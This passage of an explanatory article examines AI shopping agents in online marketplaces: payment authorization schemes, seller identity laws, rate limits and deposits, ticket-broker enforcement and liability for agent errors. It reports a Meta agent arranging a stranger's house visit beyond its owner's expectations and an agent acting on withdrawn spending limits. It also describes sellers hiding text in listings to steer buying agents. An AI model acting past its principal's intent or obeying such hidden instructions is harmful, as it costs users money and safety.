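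Mastercard also registers and verifies each agent before it can pay, according to Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce*. Approved agents pay with "agentic tokens", which stand in for the card number. In March 2026, Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a record that links the cardholder, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. Google helped develop it, and it is designed to work with AP2 (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*).

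Muse's one-time card number from Link is much simpler. A criminal who steals the number from the shop a week later can't use it. The shop receives the number in its usual checkout form, so it doesn't have to change anything, but it learns nothing about the agent.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent or its permission | What the shop can check | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The issuer of the shopper's digital credential, or the agent's maker | That the order is within limits the shopper approved | Early pilots |
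| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | That an approved agent sent the request | Open to developers since October 2025 |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | That a registered agent is paying and, with Verifiable Intent, what the shopper authorized | First purchases and regional pilots |
| Muse with Link | Nobody the shop can check with | Only that the card works | Available to Muse users |

A marketplace could combine the schemes, for example by checking Visa's signature when an agent arrives and an AP2 mandate when it pays. The simplest scheme has spread fastest, probably because it requires no work from shops.

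More than 60 companies, including Etsy, supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, in April 2026. But Lumar's *AP2* still described adoption in July as early pilots. AP2 is an optional part of Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). It applies to a purchase only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

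The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks* (2026) reports that Mastercard has said 99% of card issuers can support agentic tokens. That figure measures the banks' readiness, not how many shoppers or shops use the tokens.

### When an agent runs the shop

Buyers have the opposite problem, because they need to know who is selling. Two laws require marketplaces to find out.

Since June 2023, the US INFORM Consumers Act has covered independent sellers who make at least 200 sales of new or unused goods, worth at least $5,000 in total, within 12 months. The marketplace must collect such a seller's bank details, tax number, email address and phone number, along with an identity document or business record. It then has ten days to verify this information and must ask the seller to confirm it once a year. Sellers with at least $20,000 in annual revenue on the site must generally also show buyers their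 name, address and contact details.

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to traders however few sales they make. Before a trader can offer anything to EU consumers, the marketplace must obtain the trader's contact details, identity document, payment account and any trade register number. The trader must also promise to offer only products that comply with EU law. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable. Article 30 doesn't cover private individuals selling unwanted belongings, and it exempts most small marketplaces.

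Both laws still apply when an agent runs the shop. Under the American law, the seller is the person or business that sells, and an agent is neither. Under the EU law, a trader is someone acting for business purposes, whether directly or through somebody else. A shop owner who lets an agent write the listings, set the prices and answer every message must therefore provide the same documents as one who does this work personally. Neither law requires the owner to reveal that an agent runs the shop.

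The laws are weaker against rented accounts. Someone with genuine papers can pass the checks and then hand the account to a fraudster, whose agent runs the shop. A marketplace can make this riskier for the fraudster, who has to trust the verified person to pass on the money if the marketplace pays only into a bank account in that person's name. It can also repeat the identity check when the bank details, products and login location all change within a few days.

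A dishonest seller can also use Sybil accounts to stay below the American threshold. A seller with 10,000 sales a year is clearly covered, but if those sales are spread evenly over 51 accounts, each account has fewer than 200. The law still applies because one person is behind all the accounts, but to the marketplace they look like 51 small shops. Running that many shops by hand would take a large staff, while agents could do it cheaply. Marketplaces should therefore look for accounts that share bank details, suppliers or product photos, and add their sales together.

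### An ID for each agent

Most of these checks identify a company or a customer rather than one running agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. It compares these IDs to aircraft identifiers, which can point to one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about all 747s.

When an agent makes an offer on a camera, the marketplace could look up the agent's ID. The record might show which system the agent runs on, that system's safety certificates, any incidents it has caused, and whom to contact if it needs to be shut down. If the agent then sent the same offer 500 times, the marketplace could report that instance to its operator instead of blocking every customer of the company that provides the agent. The operator could trace the fault and warn other marketplaces.

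Chan and colleagues think IDs make the most sense where an AI system can have a large effect, for example when it makes payments or contacts people. They expect that those who deal with agents will demand IDs, which will encourage adoption. A marketplace could help by giving agents with IDs more access than those without.

The ID is only as reliable as the company that issues it. A dishonest operator can invent a safety record or give each bad agent a fresh ID. Even with an honest operator, a user can end one session and start another, so the marketplace needs an identifier that lasts longer than a session to track repeated offenses. The operator could give the marketplace a code that always stands for the same customer there but differs on every other site. The marketplace could then recognize a troublesome customer without learning the person's name, though it would still depend on the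 operator to prevent customers from opening several accounts.

### One person, one account

Sybil accounts are a problem for nearly every per-account limit. If each shopper can buy four concert tickets, a reseller with 100 accounts can buy 400. Checking an email address or phone number raises the cost of each account, but a reseller can buy addresses and numbers in bulk. Checking everyone's passport would work better, but the marketplace would have to store passport copies even for people buying a single used camera.

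Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a way to prove that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who that person is. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential, then puts one on their phone.

When a person opens an account, their phone proves that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. It also produces a code specific to that marketplace. If the same person tries to open a second account there, the phone produces the same code and the marketplace can refuse. Other marketplaces receive different codes, so they can't track the person by comparing records. The issuer can't see where the person uses the credential either.

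The person could also use the credential to vouch for an agent. A marketplace would then know that a real person was behind the offer on the camera, and could limit each person to, say, ten open offers, no matter how many agents they used. The credential wouldn't show what the person had told the agent to do, so a purchase would still need a mandate or the shopper's approval.

The limit on accounts per person depends on how many credential issuers a marketplace accepts. If it accepts five that don't check with one another, one person might open five accounts, which may be acceptable because five is far fewer than a thousand. For businesses, registration documents are a better basis for a limit, because a company isn't a person and may have good reasons to run several shops.

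People can also rent out their credentials. Suppose the reseller makes $30 on each ticket, or $120 per account. It would still be profitable to pay 100 strangers $50 each for the use of their credentials. In general, a Sybil account pays when

V > r + a,

where V is what the account earns before the marketplace closes it, r the rent for a credential and a the other costs. Personhood credentials therefore work best against abuse that earns little per account, such as holding goods in carts or sending thousands of lowball offers. They would have done little about the paid reviewers in the Facebook groups, who were real people using their own accounts.

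A marketplace can raise the price of renting a credential by applying suspensions to the person behind it. Someone who rents out a credential for $50 then risks losing the right to buy or sell there for years. But this would also punish a person whose phone was stolen, so the marketplace would need an appeals process, preferably with a human who can review the evidence.

### Objections about privacy and control

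One objection to these proofs is that they could end anonymous shopping. People can usually browse a shop without giving their name. If sites demand signatures, mandates and credentials for every page, they could record in detail what people search for and what they are willing to pay.

The designs reduce this risk in different ways. Web Bot Auth identifies the operator, not the shopper. Under AP2, the agent reveals only the parts of an open mandate required for a check, so the shop selling the headphones doesn't have to learn which other shop was on the list. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also limits what each party sees. Personhood credentials keep a person's activity on different sites separate.

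A marketplace may still learn the shopper's $85 limit, because the company that processes the payment has to see the limit to check it, and many marketplaces process payments themselves. The marketplace would learn it too late to change the price of this order, but could keep it and use it the next time the shopper wants headphones. Marketplaces should delete such limits once the period for disputes is over and keep them out of the systems that rank products or suggest prices. They should also ask for proof only when an action requires it. An agent that reads public listings needs a signature at most, while one that spends money needs a mandate or the shopper's approval.

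The other main objection is that Visa and Mastercard could end up deciding which shopping agents succeed, because each company approves the agents that can use its system. If most shops came to rely on their lists of approved agents, startups that already struggle to get onto one marketplace's list could be shut out of most shops at once.

Supporters of the open standards can answer that an operator needs no approval to sign a request. Anyone with a website can publish a key, and a marketplace can use it to check the signature without having dealt with the operator before. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would give lists of agents a common format, so a consumer group or trade association could publish its own list alongside those of the large companies. AP2 also offers an alternative to a list of trusted agent makers. A bank or wallet can issue the shopper a digital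 credential, which the shopper can use to approve mandates for any agent.

These answers are only partly convincing. The credential moves the decision from the agent's maker to the bank or wallet, but a shop still has to decide which banks and wallets to trust. A small marketplace without security staff will probably use whichever list comes with its payment system or bot protection, even if others exist. Card networks have a fair reason to be selective, since they and their banks deal with the fraud that bad agents cause. The risk is greatest when a payment company's list also decides which agents may browse. Marketplaces can avoid this by using the card networks' lists only for payments.

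## Rate limits, deposits and fees

An agent with a real, identified principal can still keep other shoppers from buying. In a test that The Verge published on October 22, 2026, reporter Mia Sato told Meta's AI agent, Muse, to add one brand's ten newest listings to her cart on The RealReal, a secondhand luxury site, and to add them again whenever the holds expired. She didn't intend to buy any of them. Muse kept all ten off sale for much of the day, apart from brief gaps between holds, until Sato ended the test, according to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026).

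Each hold lasts 20 minutes. The RealReal's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the site has only one of each item, so it can't let anyone hold items indefinitely. But the rule didn't limit how often the same shopper could start another hold. Few people would bother to return to the site every 20 minutes to exploit this. PPC Land reported that Muse asks the user before it sends an email or spends money, but a hold does neither, so that safeguard didn't help either.

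The test shows that the loophole existed, but not that anyone else used it. Muse was following Sato's instructions, and there is no evidence that another shopper gave up on a purchase. Still, The RealReal has 45 million members, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026). If one in every 100,000 members did the same with ten items each, 4,500 items would be off sale at once.

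The RealReal's technology chief, Luke Friang, first told The Verge that outside agents could continue to browse, log in and interact with the site. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that within days, the company said it would make it harder for shopping agents to log in, add items to carts and check out. These restrictions would also obstruct an agent that holds one handbag and buys it. The underlying problem is narrower, because it comes from agents being able to hold items for free while other shoppers can't buy them. A marketplace can limit holds or charge for them.

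### Token buckets

A token bucket is a common way to limit how fast software can act. Each account has a bucket that holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. Every action uses one token, and the site refuses the action if the bucket is empty. In t hours, an account can therefore take at most

b + rt

actions, which are the b tokens it may have saved plus the rt tokens that arrive in the meantime.

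Keeping ten items on hold for three hours takes 90 holds of 20 minutes each, nine per item, and removes 30 item-hours from sale. If an account can start up to ten holds at once and gains five more each hour (b = 10, r = 5), it could start only 25 holds in that time and keep the items off sale for about 8 item-hours. An ordinary shopper could still put ten dresses in a cart at once, which a flat limit of five holds an hour would prevent.

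Someone with k accounts can get around a per-account limit by taking k(b + rt) actions. Four accounts can start 100 holds in three hours, enough to keep all ten items off sale the whole time. The marketplace can't solve this by tightening the limit, because keeping a person with 100 accounts below 90 holds would mean allowing every account, including those of honest shoppers, less than one hold in three hours. The limit must therefore apply to a verified principal, so that all of one person's accounts and agents draw on the same bucket.

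| Limit applies to | How to get around it | Who may lose out unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Open more accounts | Families that share an account |
| Device or internet address | Rent more cloud machines or addresses | People who share a network, or an agent company's data center |
| Verified principal | Rent other people's identities | People who can't or won't prove who they are |
| Item | More accounts don't help | The next genuine shopper, who may get no hold |

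Per-device limits work especially badly for cloud agents. A marketplace may see thousands of Muse users arrive from a few of Meta's IP addresses and mistake them for one very active shopper.

A limit per item works even when the marketplace doesn't know who is behind an account. After a hold lapses, the site could refuse new holds on that item for 40 minutes while still letting anyone buy it. If a hold lasts h minutes and the break lasts c minutes, the item is off sale for at most h/(h + c) of the time. With 20-minute holds, that is a third, so the ten items would lose 10 item-hours instead of 30, however many accounts took part. A shopper who arrived during the break would be unable to hold the item while deciding whether to buy it.

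If the marketplace can verify principals, it can do better by allowing each one a single hold per item per day. Sato would then have kept each item off sale for only 20 minutes, or about 3 item-hours in total. The break between holds could remain as a backup against people with many accounts.

### Charging for a hold

Suppose each 20-minute hold requires a $1 deposit, which the shopper gets back by buying the item. Someone who holds ten items for three hours and buys nothing would lose $90. The cost is the same whether the holds come from one account or ninety, which is the main advantage of a charge over a rate limit.

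The deposit should roughly match the damage a hold does to other people. Imagine that a buyer for a particular handbag turns up once every ten hours on average. A 20-minute hold then has about a 1-in-30 chance of getting in that buyer's way. If one in five blocked buyers never returns, and each lost sale costs the buyer and seller $150 between them, the average damage is

1/30 × 1/5 × $150 = $1.

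The same hold does far more damage when several people want a bag within its first hour on the site, and a $1 deposit would be too little. It also wouldn't stop a rival seller who gains thousands of dollars by keeping competing handbags off sale. The marketplace could raise the deposit with the price of the item, or with the number of holds a shopper has already let lapse.

Deposits hurt people who are undecided or short of money. Someone who holds six $20 sweaters to compare them and buys one would lose $5, a quarter of the sweater's price. Even a refunded deposit ties up money in the meantime. Five free holds a day would cut that shopper's loss to $1 at most, while the person with 90 holds would still pay $85. But free holds make extra accounts valuable again, because 18 accounts could place all 90 holds without a deposit. The marketplace should therefore give free holds only to verified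 principals and charge other accounts from the first hold.

A deposit would also trigger Muse's safeguard, because the agent would be spending money and would have to ask the user first. That would stop most accidental holds, unless the user approves requests without reading them. Forfeited deposits should go to the seller whose item was on hold, because a marketplace that kept them would earn money from the behavior it is supposed to discourage.

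Some shops avoid the problem by offering no holds. The clothing shop The Walk in Wardrobe keeps an item in a shopper's basket on sale to others until checkout is complete (*What is the policy for securing items in my online shopping basket?*). No one pays a deposit, but a shopper can lose a dress while typing in a card number. An agent types faster, but it may have to wait for its user to approve the purchase. A five-minute hold that starts only at checkout, once per item, would protect both kinds of buyer.

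### Offers, messages, listings, price changes and returns

Besides capping each principal's open offers, the marketplace could make offers binding. An agent that offered $120 for each of fifty cameras would then risk having to pay $6,000. Like a deposit, this discourages offers the buyer doesn't mean, but it costs a serious buyer nothing.

A marketplace could charge a small fee for each new conversation a buyer starts beyond, say, twenty a day, and refund it if the seller answers. Replies would stay free. Charging for every message would be a mistake because it would discourage questions from people who may buy, and sellers want those questions. If a seller's agent answers everyone, the fee would always be refunded, but the messages would also take up little of that seller's time.

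New listings take up buyers' attention and push other sellers' goods down the page. A person selling one camera would hardly notice a fee of 20 cents per listing, while a fraudster posting 100,000 false listings would pay $20,000. The fee would be hardest on people who sell cheap things slowly, such as used books. Giving each verified seller some free listings, or refunding the fee when the item sells, would help them.

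Frequent price changes load the marketplace's servers and cause other sellers' software to react. A token bucket is a good way to limit price changes because a seller can save unused ones for when they matter, such as the last hours before a concert.

Returns cost the seller postage and inspection, and shops already charge for some of them. The RealReal charges $6.95 for a return at one of its stores, but waives the fee if the customer also buys something there. A return fee is unfair when the item was faulty or the listing was wrong, so the marketplace should then refund the fee. These refunds give buyers a reason to invent faults, so checking damage claims becomes more important.

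### Ticket brokers and the BOTS Act

People have long broken purchase limits on concert tickets when it was profitable. The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans circumventing the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce posted limits. It covers only event tickets, so it wouldn't apply to other goods, such as handbags.

The FTC first enforced the BOTS Act in 2021, against three groups of brokers that had resold tickets for an estimated $26.1 million. They agreed to $31.6 million in penalties but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest, according to *Ftc ticket scalping bots act first fine*. When the agency sued the broker Key Investment Group in 2025, the National Consumers League noted that it was only the second enforcement action in nearly a decade.

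According to the FTC, Ticketmaster checked whether purchases came from verifiable accounts with their own credit cards and internet addresses, and sometimes sent a code to the buyer's phone. The agency alleges that Key Investment Group got past these checks with thousands of accounts and card numbers, disguised internet addresses, and SIM boxes, which can receive codes for many phone numbers. The company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, an average of 5.6 per account, just under the limit of six. If a marketplace looks at only one account at a time, its limit can therefore appear to work even when a single buyer has exceeded it.

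Brokers go to this trouble because extra accounts are profitable. According to the complaint, Key Investment Group bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. Even if the remaining tickets were worthless, the group took in about $18 more per ticket than it had paid, before other expenses. At that margin, an extra account with a six-ticket limit would bring in about $110 per event, and the broker could reuse it. A phone number or virtual card costs only a few dollars, so needing one for each account does little to deter brokers.

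Ticket brokers can break purchase limits without bots. The FTC alleged that Elite Events, a broker that settled with the agency in 2026, employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through hundreds of accounts. In one case it used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets for a Metallica concert, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics*. With AI agents, brokers could do much of this work without paying wages.

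Key Investment Group argued that it hadn't broken the law because it had never used bots, PYMNTS reported. In April 2026, a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the case because the law isn't only about bots, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*. The same approach would suit marketplace rules for agents, which could restrict harmful buying whether software or people do it. Such rules would let an agent buy two tickets for one fan, which does no harm, but would stop a crowd hired to buy tickets under false names, even if every member is human.

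Brokers in these cases have had to pay only a small part of their official penalties. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) imposes a penalty of $10,758,000 on Elite Events and its owners, but suspends the rest once they pay $300,000, or about 3%. The brokers in the 2021 cases paid about 12%. If brokers expect to pay only what money they have left, raising the official penalty won't deter them much. The order's restrictions may matter more. They permanently forbid the defendants to use automated software to buy tickets, or to buy or pay for tickets online in anyone else's name.

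In October 2026 the FTC sued another broker, REPS & Company, over purchases of millions of tickets, according to *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics* (2026). Nobody can count the brokers the law has deterred, but evading purchase limits still seems profitable ten years after it passed. A marketplace that relies on these limits has to enforce them at the time of sale. The FTC and seven states allege that Ticketmaster didn't, and that it let brokers harvest tickets and then helped resell them at a markup.

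### When speed decides who gets the item

Even with perfect limits, an agent that can check out in two seconds will beat a person who needs a minute. This matters a great deal when 1,000 people want 100 tickets, but hardly at all for most used cameras, which seldom have two buyers at the same moment.

A queue doesn't solve the problem. Waiting takes up a person's time but is almost no burden to an agent, so agents can join early and wait in as many queues as they like. If the site admits buyers in order of arrival, they will race to join the queue when it opens instead.

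A lottery removes the advantage of speed. Suppose 900 fans and one reseller with 100 accounts enter a draw for 100 tickets. If tickets went to the fastest buyers, the reseller might get all 100. In the draw, each entry has a 10% chance, so the reseller can expect ten. With k accounts competing against n fans, the reseller's average share is k/(n + k). A reseller with 900 accounts could therefore expect half the tickets, so limiting entries to one per verified person matters even more in a lottery than in a queue.

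Lotteries also attract people who barely want a ticket, since entering is free. The marketplace can take a deposit from every entrant, return it to those who lose, and keep the deposits of winners who don't pay. Some fans can't spare the money for a few days, so the deposit should be small compared with the ticket price.

For goods that go on sale throughout the day, the marketplace can process orders in batches and treat all orders in a batch as if they had arrived together. Being faster then helps only if a batch closes between two orders. Suppose a handbag goes on sale at a random moment and an agent orders it 30 seconds before a person does. The chance that a batch closes between their orders is 50% with one-minute batches and 5% with ten-minute batches.

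The marketplace still has to choose among the orders in a batch. A random draw suits tickets that an artist has priced low so that more fans can afford them. For a one-of-a-kind handbag, the seller may prefer the highest bid, though this favors richer buyers. Both methods make buyers wait for the batch to close, which is pointless if only one person wants the item. The RealReal lets shoppers bookmark items, so it could use early bookmarks to identify the few new listings that need a batch and sell everything else immediately.

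## Who pays when an agent errs or cheats

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let the AI agent Muse handle the sale of his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer an address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit.

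EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes a seller, Robb, who gave Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or invited anyone over. Muse arranged a pickup, and the buyer waited outside for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, a detail the article credits to The Guardian, which reviewed messages from the exchange. Robb later learned that the permission covered a reply template containing the address.

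Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear at first whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". So Muse seems to have stayed within the permission as Meta defined it, but not as Robb understood it. Muse's permissions can cover a single task or transaction, according to Axios, so a narrower setting might have prevented the visit. Robb says Meta plans to make the prompt clearer.

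The buyer lost only an evening. If a similar misunderstanding costs someone $900, any of these parties could end up paying:

- the buyer, who keeps something unwanted
- the seller, who gives a refund and has to sell the item again
- the agent's developer, who compensates its user
- the marketplace, which refunds the buyer from its own funds
- a payment firm, such as the card's issuer, which refunds the buyer and can't recover the money from the seller

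In Robb's case Meta held two of these positions, because it made the agent and ran the marketplace.

### When an agent's deal binds its principal

American law accepted contracts made by software long before language models. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Under section 14, which appears in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. An "electronic agent" is any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so the term covers a simple repricing tool as well as Muse. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

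Under these laws, a contract can exist even if no human agreed to it, but they don't settle whether a particular shopper is bound by a particular order. With human agents, courts look at what the person being represented (the principal) actually allowed, called actual authority, and what the principal led the other side to believe, called apparent authority. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, which courts often follow, treats a program as a tool rather than a legal agent. That probably makes it harder for the principal to avoid responsibility for what the program does. A seller who receives an order from a shopper's own account has good reason to rely on it and can't see the shopper's private instructions to the program.

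Ontario, where Robb lives, also allows contracts between a person and an electronic agent. The buyer of the keyboard saw messages from Robb's account and had no sign that he hadn't approved them. The buyer could therefore have argued that Robb had agreed to sell, though a court could have awarded little beyond the cost of the trip.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that. A seller might therefore be unable to rely on a private shopper's order for 400 identical cameras, but could rely on an order for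 one camera at its listed price, even if the shopper wanted something else.

A business is also responsible for what its agent tells customers. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) cites the ruling as a warning to companies that hand tasks to agents.

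*Moffatt* is a limited precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline hadn't taken reasonable care over what it told a customer, so the case doesn't show when an agent's promise becomes a contract. But the same reasoning would apply to a camera shop whose agent wrongly assures a buyer that the shutter works. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar point in September 2026, when he warned against using agents to shield companies from blame, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026).

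### Mistakes, old permissions and second thoughts

UETA's rule on mistakes was written for people dealing with machines. If a shopper types 11 instead of 1 and the shop's software offers no chance to correct it, the shopper can cancel the order by acting promptly and returning the goods unused. If the shopper's own agent mistakenly orders 11, the rule doesn't clearly apply, because the shopper didn't make the error.

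Ordinary contract law then applies. One party's mistake is usually a reason to cancel only if the other side caused it or had reason to know about it, or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. When programs trade with each other, it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault had led a Singapore exchange to execute trades in ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. The majority considered what the programmer of the winning party's software had known up to the time of the trades, and found no knowledge of the other side's mistake. That test works for a program with fixed rules but fits a language model poorly, because no programmer chose the model's offers.

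An agent can also act on permission that its principal has already withdrawn. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company authorizes an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realizes the limit is a mistake and lowers it to $10,000. The agent last checked its limit when the negotiation began several days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new one. The seller did nothing wrong, and the company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. The paper proposes that agents confirm before committing and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period.

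EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays the return postage. This makes many agent errors easy to fix, because nobody has to prove what went wrong. The right doesn't cover purchases from private individuals or certain goods, such as custom-made items. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so American shoppers depend on the seller's or marketplace's return policy.

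The European Commission proposed rules specifically for buying agents on November 11, 2026, as part of its Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would require an agent's developer to let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. If the developer earns money for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever the setting. Consumers would keep their existing rights even if the agent bought something without their confirmation.

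According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Most consumers would probably choose some confirmation before a purchase. In a survey of 25,590 people cited in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

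### When a marketplace answers for its sellers

A right to a refund is little use if the seller has vanished, so buyers often turn to the marketplace. The best-known American cases concern dangerous goods. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from an independent seller, and it exploded and burned her severely. Amazon had taken the payment and stored and shipped the battery. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, that is, without proof that it was careless. *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) extended this to a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly, because Amazon still had a large role in the sale.

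Courts in other states disagree. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2021 that Amazon wasn't the seller of another company's product, because Amazon never owned it. Even in California, these cases don't help someone whose agent bought the wrong camera, because strict product liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property, but not money wasted on a disappointing product.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a site as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It didn't protect Amazon in *Bolger*, because the claim was about Amazon's role in supplying the battery rather than the words in the listing. It would probably protect a marketplace from a claim over instructions that a seller hid in a listing. The protection looks much weaker if the marketplace's own agent invents a product feature, since the marketplace would then be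 the source of the information.

In the EU, a marketplace that hosts sellers' listings isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. The Digital Services Act removes this exemption for consumer claims when the site presents a product in a way that would make an average consumer think the site, or a seller under its control, is supplying it. A marketplace's own agent makes this confusion more likely. If it recommends a camera, answers questions and takes the payment in one conversation, the buyer may never notice another company's name. Even without the exemption, the marketplace is liable only if the buyer has a claim under national or other EU law.

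The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI that runs in the cloud, as a product, so a developer can be strictly liable for a defective agent. A marketplace that presents goods as if it supplied them can also be liable when no responsible company in the EU can be identified. It can avoid this liability by naming such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

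The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. If an agent buys a counterfeit charger that burns down a kitchen, the owner has a claim against the charger's maker, and perhaps one against the agent's developer. If the charger just doesn't fit the phone, the owner has no claim under the directive. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

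### One wrong $900 purchase

Suppose an American shopper lets an outside agent spend up to $1,000 by credit card. The agent pays a small camera shop $900 for a medium-format film camera. The shopper wanted one that takes the more common 35mm film. The visible part of the listing gives the film size correctly. There are three possible causes:

- **Vague instructions.** The shopper asked only for "a good film camera under $1,000".
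- **Model error.** The shopper specified 35mm, and the agent misread the listing.
- **Manipulated listing.** The shopper specified 35mm, but the shop had hidden text telling agents that the camera met every requirement.

| Cause | Contract with the shop | Credit card dispute | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instructions | Binding | Shopper probably loses | Whether obvious but unstated conditions limit the agent's authority |
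| Model error | Probably binding, unless the shop had reason to know | Uncertain, but the shop has the better case | Whether exceeding instructions makes a payment unauthorized |
| Manipulated listing | Shopper can probably cancel for misrepresentation | Shopper has the better case | Whether deceiving an agent counts as misdescribing the goods |

With the vague request, the agent did what the shopper asked, but the shopper may still dispute the purchase because instructions always leave something out. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The traveler could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. That argument is weaker for the camera, because plenty of people want medium format.

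When an agent's model makes an error, who pays depends on whether the payment was "unauthorized". For US credit cards, Regulation Z caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. But use is unauthorized only if the person who made the payment had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. If the agent counts as having apparent authority, the shopper owes the full amount of a $900 purchase instead of at most $50. No regulator has applied this test to an AI agent.

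The official commentary on Regulation E, which covers debit cards, offers a closer comparison. If someone lends a card to a relative who spends more than agreed, the cardholder is fully liable until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use it. A bank could argue that an agent is like the relative. The shopper could answer that a faulty agent is more like a malfunctioning payment system because, unlike the relative, it does not knowingly ignore a limit. According to Chargeflow, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued no guidance on this by November 2026.

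Visa has been clearer. It released its first rules for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. The October edition of the rules makes a cardholder responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider", the company whose agent pays. The rules also require the agent to use only criteria the cardholder set, but they don't explain what happens if it uses others and the cardholder disputes the charge. Visa's private rules can't override the federal cap on liability for unauthorized use, though they may help a bank argue that the use was authorized.

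These rules weaken the earlier, more hopeful conclusion of *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that current practices appeared robust. The paper noted that a card issuer can often reverse a payment, known as a chargeback, when the cardholder believes an agent exceeded its authority. But Visa hasn't added a dispute category for agents, so when a cardholder denies an online purchase, the dispute still goes through the existing category, according to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* finds it largely unresolved how merchants, issuers and agent platforms split losses beyond simple fraud.

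The shopper has the strongest claim when the listing was manipulated. A buyer can usually cancel a contract that the seller obtained through a false statement. The shop might object that the shopper never read the hidden text, but a court is unlikely to accept this because the shop wrote the text for the shopper's agent. A card dispute is less certain to succeed. The shopper can argue that the camera was "not as described" if the hidden text made a false claim about it, but that argument is weak if the text only ordered the agent to buy immediately, because the visible description was then accurate.

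The shopper also has to prove what the agent saw, but the shop can delete the hidden text after the sale. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent's own record is often the only evidence of the terms the shop displayed. Agents also have trouble with ordinary listings. In the researchers' test of 330 online stores, software that identified itself could work out the full price, including tax and shipping, at only 18.

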